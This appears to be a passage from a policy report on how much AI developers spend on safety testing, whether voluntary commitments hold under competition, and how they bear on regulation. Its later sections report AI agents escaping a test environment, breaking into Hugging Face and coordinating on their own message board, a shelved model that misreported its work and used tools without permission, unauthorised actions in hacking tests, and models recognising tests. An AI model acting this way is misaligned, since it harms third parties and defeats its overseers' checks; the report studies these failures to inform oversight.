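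Jones uses the model to make a good case that a rich society should pay a lot to remove a risk of around 1 per cent if it knows how. The model is much weaker evidence on whether society knows how, because Jones had to assume how effective the spending would be rather than measure it.

### Why the country's figure does not set a company's testing budget

One per cent of American GDP is roughly $290 billion a year. Anthropic's total compute and infrastructure expense in the first half of 2026 was about $9 billion. No developer could spend anything close to the sums in Jones's model on testing, but those sums represent a country's total spending on anything that reduces the risk, which could include alignment research, government inspectors or defences against engineered diseases. If other safeguards would save more lives per dollar than further tests, a country could be spending far too little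 on AI risk even though its developers were already testing enough.

A company also has different incentives from a country. Jones points out that AI developers' decisions have huge effects on other people, so a developer that considers only its own losses will spend less on safety than society would want. Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips and use the revenue to fund safety research. Such a tax would address the gap in incentives without anyone having to decide what fraction of its budget a company should spend on testing.

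A share of consumption and a share of publications are not comparable, but Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) compares them. It calculates that, even on the low risk estimates of the computer scientist Yann LeCun, society should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent of its consumption every year to avoid an AI catastrophe. It contrasts this with the estimate that 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications are on safety, and concludes that underinvestment is "colossal". The 10 per cent is also what society would give up to be certain of avoiding the catastrophe, which no safety budget can guarantee.

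In a forum post, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), Impatient_Longtermist (2025) divides Jones's totals by an estimate of just over $100 million for global AI safety spending in 2024, and concludes that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times more. A commenter replied that some charities save a life for about $5,000, roughly 2,000 times less than the value Jones places on a life, so the same money might save far more lives elsewhere. This is a fair objection to using Jones's result as a list of priorities, though Impatient_Longtermist answered that Jones was applying the ordinary standards of government cost-benefit analysis.

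### Where extra safety compute should come from

In Gan's economic model, a developer has a limited stock of chips, so more compute for safety research means less for customers or for research that makes models more capable. Gan asks which of these two cuts reduces danger more for each unit of service that customers lose.

The model covers 18 months at one developer, from the point where AI can fully automate coding to the point where it outperforms top experts at almost everything. At the start, 50 per cent of compute goes to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers. If nothing changes, the probability that people lose control of AI is 75 per cent, a figure Gan takes from an example by the AI Futures Project rather than from data. A regulator can reduce this probability, but must not deprive customers of more than 11.5 per cent of the services they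 would have received over the 18 months or delay progress by more than a year.

Taking compute from capability research slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time before each new level of danger, whereas taking it from customers leaves the pace unchanged. In Gan's baseline, a percentage point of compute taken from capability research removes 25 per cent more danger than one taken from customers. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the chips that become available once capability research is finished.

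Where the regulator should get the extra safety compute therefore depends on how many of those chips customers can eventually use. If customers would end up with more than 63.5 per cent of all compute, the regulator should take the extra safety compute from them. If they would end up with less, it should also slow capability research.

Three assumptions largely determine where that threshold lies:

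- **How much a cut slows research.** The larger the share of compute that capability research already has, the less each point taken from it delays progress. Once it has more than 64 per cent, it is the cheaper source however many chips customers can use.
- **How much safety researchers learn from extra compute.** Gan assumes that half of their learning needs no dedicated compute and that the rest has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 per cent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. If nine tenths of learning needed no dedicated compute, slowing capability research would always be cheaper.
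- **How customers value compute.** If they get little benefit from the last units they use, they lose little by giving up a few, but each further cut hurts more. The faster this loss grows, the stronger the case for taking compute from capability research instead.

At Anthropic, at least 73 per cent of compute spending did not serve paying customers. That is above 64 per cent, so Gan concludes that extra safety compute should come from slowing capability research. This conclusion is plausible but uncertain, because the 73 per cent includes more than capability research, which could account for less than 64 per cent on its own.

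Reducing customers' services by the maximum allowed, at a constant rate, would raise the safety share from 5 to 14.8 per cent and lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 58 per cent. Concentrating the same loss early in the period would lower the probability to 51 per cent. The 14.8 per cent figure follows from the limit on lost services and is not an estimate of the right safety share. A regulator willing to accept a larger loss would choose a higher figure. Gan does not model testing separately from other safety research.

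### Should there be a minimum share?

Several writers have proposed a minimum anyway. Bengio and colleagues made the best-known proposal, which is one third of R&D budgets. The physician's essay suggests spending at least one dollar on assurance for every ten spent on training, but bases this partly on its comparison with drugs. The AI Futures Project recommends trialling a minimum of 5 to 20 per cent of compute for safety research.

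A fixed percentage gives companies a reason to relabel their work. Suppose a law requires 5 per cent of R&D compute to go to safety, and a company that spends $5 billion on R&D compute currently devotes $100 million to it. To find the other $150 million, the company could take compute away from its engineers, or it could reclassify $150 million of its work on teaching models to follow instructions as safety, which would cost nothing. It could also run the same cheap benchmark thousands of times. A company that found a way to do equally good red-teaming for half the price would have to spend the savings on something else that counted as safety.

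A constant share also does not vary with danger, so a company whose latest model is harmless would have the same target as one whose model has just tried to escape its test environment. The AI Futures Project would ideally have independent assessors estimate each company's risk and require it to stay below a limit. A company could meet the limit by withdrawing a misbehaving model or choosing a safer design, neither of which necessarily raises the share it spends on safety. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a proposal from an American policy institute, would encourage companies to move resources into safety or useful applications only after their automated research crosses a defined risk threshold.

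Supporters of a minimum can reply that a simple rule is harder to corrupt than a risk assessment. Risk assessors have to use judgement, and companies will press them to find that their models are safe. A government could also use such assessments to punish a company it dislikes, as the AI Futures Project warns, whereas a compute share applies to every developer equally. An employee who sees that a company has used half the required compute can report a clear violation. Competitors would all bear the cost, so no company would fall behind by obeying.

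These are good reasons for a minimum on spending for safety research as a whole, provided that auditors can check what companies count as safety research or that companies have to publish the work. They are less persuasive for a minimum on testing alone. Testing is such a small part of R&D that a company could satisfy the rule by relabelling a little of its other work, and it could comply without testing for the most serious danger. A low minimum would probably make the most difference at companies that now test very little, while a developer already above it would have no new reason to do more.

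## Whether voluntary testing commitments hold under pressure

No law sets a minimum for frontier developers' spending on safety testing, so how much they test depends largely on their own voluntary promises. Keeping these promises costs a company little until a rival gets close, and it costs most when a competitor is about to release a better model, because every week of testing then loses sales.

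### Why both companies may cut testing

Suppose two companies are about to release competing models. If both test fully, each earns $10 billion. A company that cuts its testing can release first and take $3 billion of sales from a rival that is still testing. But each company that cuts testing raises the chance of a serious accident by ten percentage points. An accident would cost each company $20 billion, whoever caused it, because customers would stop trusting AI. So each cut costs each company $2 billion on average.

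These invented figures give the following expected profits, in billions of dollars:

| | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | A 10, B 10 | A 5, B 11 |
| **A cuts testing** | A 11, B 5 | A 6, B 6 |

If B tests, A earns $11 billion by cutting testing and $10 billion by testing. If B cuts, A earns $6 billion by cutting and $5 billion by testing. Whatever B does, A earns more by cutting, and the same is true for B. Both therefore cut and earn $6 billion each, although each would earn $10 billion if neither cut. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises here because A ignores most of the harm from its cut, which costs B $5 billion in added risk and lost sales.

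A promise to test changes nothing in the table unless breaking it is expensive. Cutting testing gains a company $1 billion, so an average penalty above that would be enough to stop it. Liability could be enough if the company that caused an accident also had to pay more than $10 billion in damages, because the ten-point increase in risk would then cost it more on average than it gained. Liability works only if victims can prove whose model harmed them and the company can afford to pay.

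Damage to a company's reputation or customers' refusal to buy untested models could also be enough, but only if the public finds out about the cut. If the chance of discovery is one in four, the company must stand to lose more than $4 billion of business. Outside checks raise that chance and also let each company promise to test for as long as the other does. If each can see what the other is doing, a company that cuts can expect its rival to follow, so its choice is between $10 billion and $6 billion.

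If releasing first were worth $1.5 billion instead of $3 billion, both companies would do better to test. A developer that can run most of its tests during training, without delaying the launch, therefore has much less reason to cut them.

Voluntary testing commitments are under strong commercial pressure. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to list their shares at valuations of several trillion dollars, which they will have to justify with better models. Customers can also switch to cheaper, downloadable models, which some regard as safer. Some outside evaluators have close ties to the companies, which weakens their checks.

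Anthropic makes a version of the race argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The policy describes a "collective action problem" in which "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" if one careful company paused while others went ahead. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

The table leaves out any concern leaders might have for people outside the two companies. Leaders who would give up more than $1 billion to avoid a ten-percentage-point rise in the risk of an accident would test regardless of what their rival did.

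### What companies promised and how much they did

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight promises to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The first promise was to have employees and outsiders red-team models for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The original text covered only models more powerful than any then available, and the White House created no way to check whether companies complied.

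The companies that signed up at the Seoul summit in 2024 promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had still not published the safety framework they had promised.

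The summit probably had some effect on the other twelve. More than half of the frameworks appeared in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). But not all of them contain the central promise. In its December 2025 comparison, METR found that nine of the twelve set conditions for stopping a release and eight set conditions for stopping development.

The most detailed check on the White House promises is Wang, Huang and colleagues' *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company used external red-teamers. A company got a point only if its own public documents showed, by the end of 2024, that it had met the indicator. Two of them independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team discussed the rest.

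The sixteen companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13 per cent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk named in the commitment. By contrast, all sixteen published what their models could do, which also helps to promote their products.

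Companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The study's abstract gives an average score of 17 per cent, but its results section gives 22.9 per cent. The lower figure fits the individual scores, since eleven companies scored zero, three met two of the three indicators, and the other two can have met only one each.

These scores measure companies' disclosures better than their conduct. A company that tested thoroughly but published nothing would get no points for its tests, even though secrecy about security can be sensible. But the scoring was also generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other behaviour contradicted them. The scores also can't show how much the promises changed companies' behaviour, since OpenAI and Anthropic might have red-teamed their models anyway.

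A company can also keep its commitments easily if they require very little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the texts of twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the standard is demanding for such a young industry. But a framework that matched the highest score achieved on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent overall, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying one another.

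For major decisions such as pausing development, most frameworks used phrases like "may consider", which make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has broken a commitment. Several also measured risk relative to competitors. If every company promises only to be no more dangerous than its rivals, all of them can become more dangerous together without breaking a promise.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

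In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to study how to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The compute was for alignment research rather than testing, but the promise is the best available test of whether a company will keep a voluntary commitment to devote a fixed share of its resources to safety.

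The words "secured to date" limited the promise from the start. They fixed the total at its July 2023 level, so the promised amount would become a smaller and smaller share of OpenAI's compute as the company bought more chips. The timing was also unclear. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites a source who said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. The source mentioned three possible readings, shown here as percentages of the compute secured by July 2023:

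| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 20% spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Most of it at the end | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 14–17 |

About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 per cent. OpenAI gave it far less in the quarterly compute budget, and senior managers routinely rejected its requests for extra chips. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company in May 2024, ten months after the announcement. OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people and reassigned its members. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

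Kahn's sources were anonymous, but they largely agreed with one another and with Leike. They disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said compute became harder to get after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. Another said it had been hard to get from the beginning. Several thought Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute, which would mean the promise depended on one executive's standing in the company.

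OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike on X and wrote that safety work had to "match the stakes of each new model". They said they wanted to emphasise testing models in development more than theories about how to make future ones safe. Kahn reports no explanation in their post of what had happened to the 20 per cent. A former researcher cited in Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) said that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who worked on the safety of human-level AI had left by August 2024.

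Tech Brew reports that a later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at around 1 to 2 per cent of compute, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. If that percentage refers to the compute secured by July 2023, it matches the last row of the table, and OpenAI could have claimed to be on schedule until it disbanded the team.

OpenAI's leaders may have meant their promise of a percentage of compute for the safety team when they made it, and then found more urgent uses for the chips. But they didn't tell even that team how to calculate the percentage, which they probably would have done if they had expected to be held to it. Whatever their motive, publishing the percentage did not protect the team's compute when other teams wanted it.

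### Shorter tests and weaker promises

Time for testing has also come under pressure. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its models. Testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. Eight people familiar with the matter also told the Financial Times that testing had become less thorough and less well resourced, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

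A shorter test may be as good as a longer one, because automation has sped up many tests and a small update to a model may need less checking than a new model. But some dangers take time to find. One person involved in testing GPT-4 said that dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*. The same article describes an earlier report that OpenAI sent invitations to the GPT-4o launch party before its safety team had run the tests.

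Later in 2025, OpenAI reported giving outside testers of GPT-5 two to three weeks, longer than those few days but far short of six months.

Companies have also weakened their promises to act on test results. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had diluted or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to specified dangers. Some had made pausing depend on what competitors did. Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the index, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

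The grades reflect a strict view of the risks. The institute has long campaigned for strong action against them, and several of the experts share its concerns, as Axios points out. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that let customers adapt their models and add their own safety controls. The finding about promises to pause depends less on the experts' opinions, because anyone can compare the old and new texts.

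Anthropic has explained its policy change in the most detail. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped this requirement. Anthropic now distinguishes between measures it plans to take regardless of what its competitors do and measures it recommends for the whole industry.

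In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- **Ambiguous tests.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But slower, more realistic studies had not shown that the risk was high, and better models appeared before the studies finished.
- **Politics.** Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
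- **Cost and difficulty.** One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, the research organisation RAND had described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

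Anthropic argues, with some justification, that a pause by one company may achieve little if careless rivals release equally capable models anyway. By Anthropic's account, the old policy also pushed the company to build better classifiers for blocking dangerous biological requests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. But a promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before it had to bear that expense.

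The current policy still commits Anthropic to delay its most capable models in two situations: when it has a clear lead over its competitors, and when it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can show their risks are contained and Anthropic has not yet done the same. Neither covers a close race against a careless rival, when the pressure to cut testing is greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but does not promise to.

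In terms of the payoff table, Anthropic promises to be careful if B is careful. That can be a good strategy because it rewards B for testing. But Anthropic needs reliable evidence of what B does, and companies publish little such evidence.

In an earlier revision, in October 2024, Anthropic removed a rule about using 1 per cent of compute to draw out a model's full abilities and replaced it with a general requirement to match the efforts of likely attackers, according to its record of changes to the policy. The 1 per cent rule was the closest thing to a fixed testing budget in any of the promises described here. Anthropic also allowed six months of improvements to a trained model, instead of three, before it had to repeat its full assessment. It said the shorter interval had forced teams to favour frequent tests over better ones.

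That explanation is plausible. A general requirement could lead to more testing than a fixed 1 per cent, but it also makes a shortfall harder to detect. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments with the February 2026 change. They ask why any other company should keep such a promise if Anthropic cannot. Laws in California and the European Union now give some published frameworks legal force, but a company can still rewrite its own framework.

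Many AI developers have published almost nothing about their safety tests. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 models (3.6 per cent), only nine of which had results available by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

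The companies may have tested privately, as SemiAnalysis acknowledges. The 857 models presumably also include small ones and minor variants that need little testing, and some came out before any developer had made a commitment. Of the nine developers, only Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and MiniMax signed the Seoul commitments, so in most cases the lack of published test results broke no promise. It still adds to competitive pressure, because an American company that wants to cut its testing can point to rivals whose tests nobody can see.

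### Launches that testing stopped or delayed

The best evidence that testing can override commercial plans is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to cancel the planned October launch of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, after researchers raised concerns during internal tests. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. However, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it was less honest about what it had and had not done, and more likely to press on with a task without asking permission, even using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

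Ray reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) that OpenAI confirmed it had shelved the model and said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The company moved on to making future models safer rather than delaying the launch to repair this one. Zeff calls this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety.

The decision shows that alignment tests at OpenAI could stop a launch only weeks away. It is less clear that the company acted against its own interests. An agent that lies about its work and exceeds its instructions is both dangerous and a poor product, and customers might soon have complained. OpenAI also had another strong model to sell, GPT-6 Astra, which it had released less than a month before. And the decision followed a summer of alarming incidents, when another one would have been especially damaging.

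A harder case is a model that serves its users well but endangers other people, as GPT-6 Astra did because of its hacking ability. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached "critical", the highest level of danger in its safety framework. It slowed the release, expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). These steps followed the framework, which requires safeguards for models at that level during development as well as before release.

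OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after that announcement. It concluded that the model had indeed reached the critical level, and could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company significantly strengthened its protections against harmful hacking. A limited group of organisations got access first, and OpenAI planned to open the model to paying ChatGPT customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

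The framework therefore changed what OpenAI did, but it apparently delayed the model by weeks rather than months. Whether that was long enough depends on how well the new safeguards work, which cannot be judged from the length of the delay.

Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares the gradual release with Anthropic's earlier decision to restrict access to its Mythos model. Restricting a release loses some sales but costs much less than cancelling it, because the company can still charge selected customers and claim to have the most capable model. It also gives organisations time to repair their systems before more people can use the model to attack them. Companies under commercial pressure can more easily take precautions of this kind than accept an open-ended pause.

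### What testing had missed before the Hugging Face break-in

In the most serious failure of the summer, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment during testing in July 2026, breached some of the company's internal systems and broke into Hugging Face. Investigators later found that the agents had set up their own message board, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

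OpenAI already treated cyberattacks as one of the main dangers in its framework, and the agents were being tested. But measuring how well a model can hack does not show whether it will hack something outside the test, or whether many agents working together will do things that one would not. The testers also relied on the test environment to contain the agents, and it failed to. Checking the environment, and how the agents behaved when they found a way out, was at least as important as the score the test was meant to produce.

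Timing was another weakness. The White House promises were about making products safe before public release, but Hugging Face needed protection before OpenAI had decided to release anything. The Seoul text does cover risks during training, though only "as appropriate". In its July 2026 index, based on evidence from before the break-in, the Future of Life Institute had advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before, rather than after, its staff used models widely.

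Anthropic and Meta had the same problem as OpenAI, and each reported that models had escaped from test environments. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into a public software project. Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Outside evaluators who test models that are good at hacking can therefore face the same danger as developers.

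After the break-in, OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks to strengthen its defences, as Seetharaman reported for Reuters. Stopping research is expensive, and rivals had no obligation to stop too. But OpenAI's agents had already harmed another company, and doing nothing would also have hurt OpenAI. The pause is good evidence that OpenAI can slow down in an emergency, but weaker evidence that it would do so because of a worrying test result that nobody outside the company knew about.

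OpenAI went on to test GPT-6 Astra with a "honeypot", a situation designed to tempt a model into misbehaving. Six days after the release, it added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It advised readers to consider the results alongside signs that the model could tell when it was being tested. Even 3,000 honeypot runs without a failure would support a statistical estimate only for similar situations, and a model that recognises the test may behave differently when it has a real opportunity to misbehave.

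## Whether voluntary testing weakens or delays regulation

A developer that tests its models voluntarily also gives lawmakers a reason not to regulate it. When the company publicises its testing, voters, campaigners and legislators see less need for a law, so fewer of them spend time and money trying to get one passed. The legislature then drops the bill, postpones it, or passes a version that requires roughly what the leading companies already do.

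Companies may do more than the law requires to signal that they are solving a problem themselves and that new rules are unnecessary, according to Neil Malhotra, a political economist at Stanford (Stanford GSB, 2019). One of his examples is the circuit breaker, which halts trading when share prices fall sharply and may help stock exchanges avoid new taxes.

Voluntary testing can weaken or delay regulation whatever the company's motive, because sincere testing reassures the public as much as testing for show. It can also make a law requiring tests easier to pass, since companies that already test have less reason to oppose it.

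### When doing without a law can be better

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), which deals with pollution, sets out the standard economic model of this behaviour. Companies first decide how far to restrain themselves. The public then decides whether to pay the cost of campaigning for a law. If it does, both sides lobby and the government sets a rule. Companies can prevent this by restraining themselves enough that a campaign would not be worth its cost to the public.

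Suppose a law requiring full testing would prevent $100 million of harm a year and cost a developer $20 million. Campaigning for the law would cost the public $30 million, and fighting the campaign would cost the developer $10 million. If the developer does no testing, the public campaigns and wins, for a net gain of $70 million.

Now suppose the developer voluntarily does $10 million of testing, which prevents $75 million of harm. A law would prevent only another $25 million of harm, less than the cost of the campaign, so the public doesn't campaign for one. The table compares this outcome with the law and with a third possibility, in which the voluntary testing looks just as good but prevents only $20 million of harm.

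| Outcome, in millions of dollars | Public | Developer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law after a campaign | 70 | −30 | 40 |
| Good voluntary testing, no law | 75 | −10 | 65 |
| Poor voluntary testing that looks good, no law | 20 | −5 | 15 |

Both sides do better with good testing than with a law, because neither pays for the political fight. This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers, because a well-informed public abandons a campaign only if voluntary testing leaves it at least as well off as winning would. Maxwell and colleagues established conditions under which self-regulation leaves nobody worse off, counting the costs of influencing policy.

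The result depends on the public knowing how good the testing is. In the third row, the public gives up a law worth $70 million to it in exchange for testing worth $20 million. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* similarly argues that, for companies in general, the benefits of self-regulation depend on genuine effort rather than "greenwashing" and may be smaller than those of government rules. Outsiders have difficulty judging AI testing because, as Chaudhury found, they can directly verify few of developers' public claims.

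The result also depends on a credible threat of a public campaign. If campaigning cost more than $100 million, the public would never do it, and the developer would have no political reason to test. If the industry's political spending doubled the cost of a campaign to $60 million, testing would need to prevent just over $40 million of harm to stop one, instead of just over $70 million.

There is some evidence that companies respond to the threat of regulation. Maxwell and colleagues used membership of conservation groups as a measure of how likely regulation was, and found that companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals more when the threat rose. In Egorov and Harstad's model, from *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, companies restrain themselves to prevent regulation, and activists start and continue boycotts to make it more likely.

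### Experiments on voters, activists and officials

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested the middle step, in which people see less need for a law. They ran experiments on how companies' voluntary environmental programmes affected demand for government regulation among voters, activists and government officials, three groups that ask for environmental rules. The conservation group Audubon helped to arrange the study of activists.

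Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government rules. This is perhaps most surprising for activists, who know the subject and have the most reason to distrust a company's promises. The effect on officials matters most for legislation, because they help write and enforce the rules.

The experiments measured what people said they wanted, not whether a law passed. In a real campaign, opponents would also point out the weaknesses of a voluntary programme. The experiments were also about pollution, which people have decades of experience of regulating. They are good reason to expect the same effect in AI policy, but not to assume it would be as large.

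The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined the voluntary programme. Frontier AI developers have not all done so, since most leading Chinese developers never signed the Seoul commitments, and some companies that signed were slow to keep them. Companies that refuse to test therefore make relying on voluntary testing both less safe and harder to defend politically.

### What companies said against SB 1047

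California's SB 1047 was the first major American bill to make safety precautions compulsory for frontier developers. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The final version would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year.

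Wiener argued that the bill would require large developers to do what they had already promised to do, which was to test their models for catastrophic risks. OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter in August 2024, arguing that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle risks to national security. Meta objected that developers who release their models for anyone to download could be liable for what other people did with them. Trade groups such as the Chamber of Progress also warned about the effect on innovation.

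Existing tests were therefore not the main argument against the bill. No company or trade group appears to have cited the share of its budget spent on safety testing.

Anthropic's position was more mixed. It accepted a duty to prepare for dangers but resisted letting officials judge the preparations in advance. In July 2024 it asked Wiener to drop a proposed new agency and to limit what the state could do before any harm had occurred. Under its proposal, each company would decide what its safety plan contained, and the state could act at that stage only if a company had no plan, failed to follow its plan, made false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk.

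Wiener made many of the changes, and in August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. He noted that some companies still had no safety plan and that nothing stopped companies from misleading the public about their test results, both of which are arguments against relying on voluntary testing.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it applied only to the largest models and ignored whether a system was used in risky settings. His veto message did not rely on the companies' own tests, so it offers little support for the idea that voluntary testing led to the veto. A year later, California passed SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks like those that several of them already had. It demands less than SB 1047 would have and omits the compulsory outside audits.

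### Existing safety work as an argument for and against laws

Companies have used their safety work more directly in other debates. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials not to treat general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as high-risk by default. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now complained that OpenAI boasted about its safety work but resisted making it a legal minimum.

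OpenAI made the clearest such argument in an August 2025 letter to Newsom. It asked California to treat a developer as complying with the state's rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The obvious agency for such an agreement was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models that companies submit voluntarily. A voluntary agreement that a company might be able to leave would then have replaced a duty under state law. OpenAI could fairly reply that duplicate tests waste time and that the European code supports a binding law.

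Anthropic cited existing practice when it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, saying that the bill would formalise what it and many other frontier developers already did. The companies that made the White House commitments of 2023 intended to keep them until regulations on the same subjects came into force. Three months later, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their red-teaming results to the government. Voluntary testing did not prevent a mandatory rule in that case, although President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

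A company can also delay a law by arguing that nobody yet knows how to write a good one. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei gives this uncertainty as the reason Anthropic had asked only for transparency. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He adds that transparency was never enough but had "felt like all that was possible".

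The argument was reasonable at the time because the tests were immature. It also suited Anthropic, which had two more years without a federal law on how it should test. Readers can usefully check whether a company changes its position when its own reason for waiting no longer applies. Anthropic did so publicly in June 2026.

### The companies that ask for binding rules

Amodei now compares frontier models to aircraft. He argues that the models should have to pass technical tests and audits, and that the government should be able to block or reverse a release that does not meet high safety standards. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarises the company's proposals, which would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and have at least one qualified outside evaluator review them. Penalties would depend on global revenue and rise with repeated violations.

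The rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, at companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI R&D. They would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and the automation of AI research. The R&D threshold would at least make R&D spending legally relevant, although a company close to $1 billion would have a reason to count its R&D narrowly.

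In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft at the beginning of June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have overridden state laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI. A bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main requirements as risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. The bill also aims to avoid rules that differ from state to state.

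In September, after the summer's incidents, OpenAI also asked for compulsory national rules, including independent assessment and evaluations that a model must pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Days later Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, endorsed the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent audits. This was the first time OpenAI had supported a federal requirement of this kind, though it supported only parts of the bill (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

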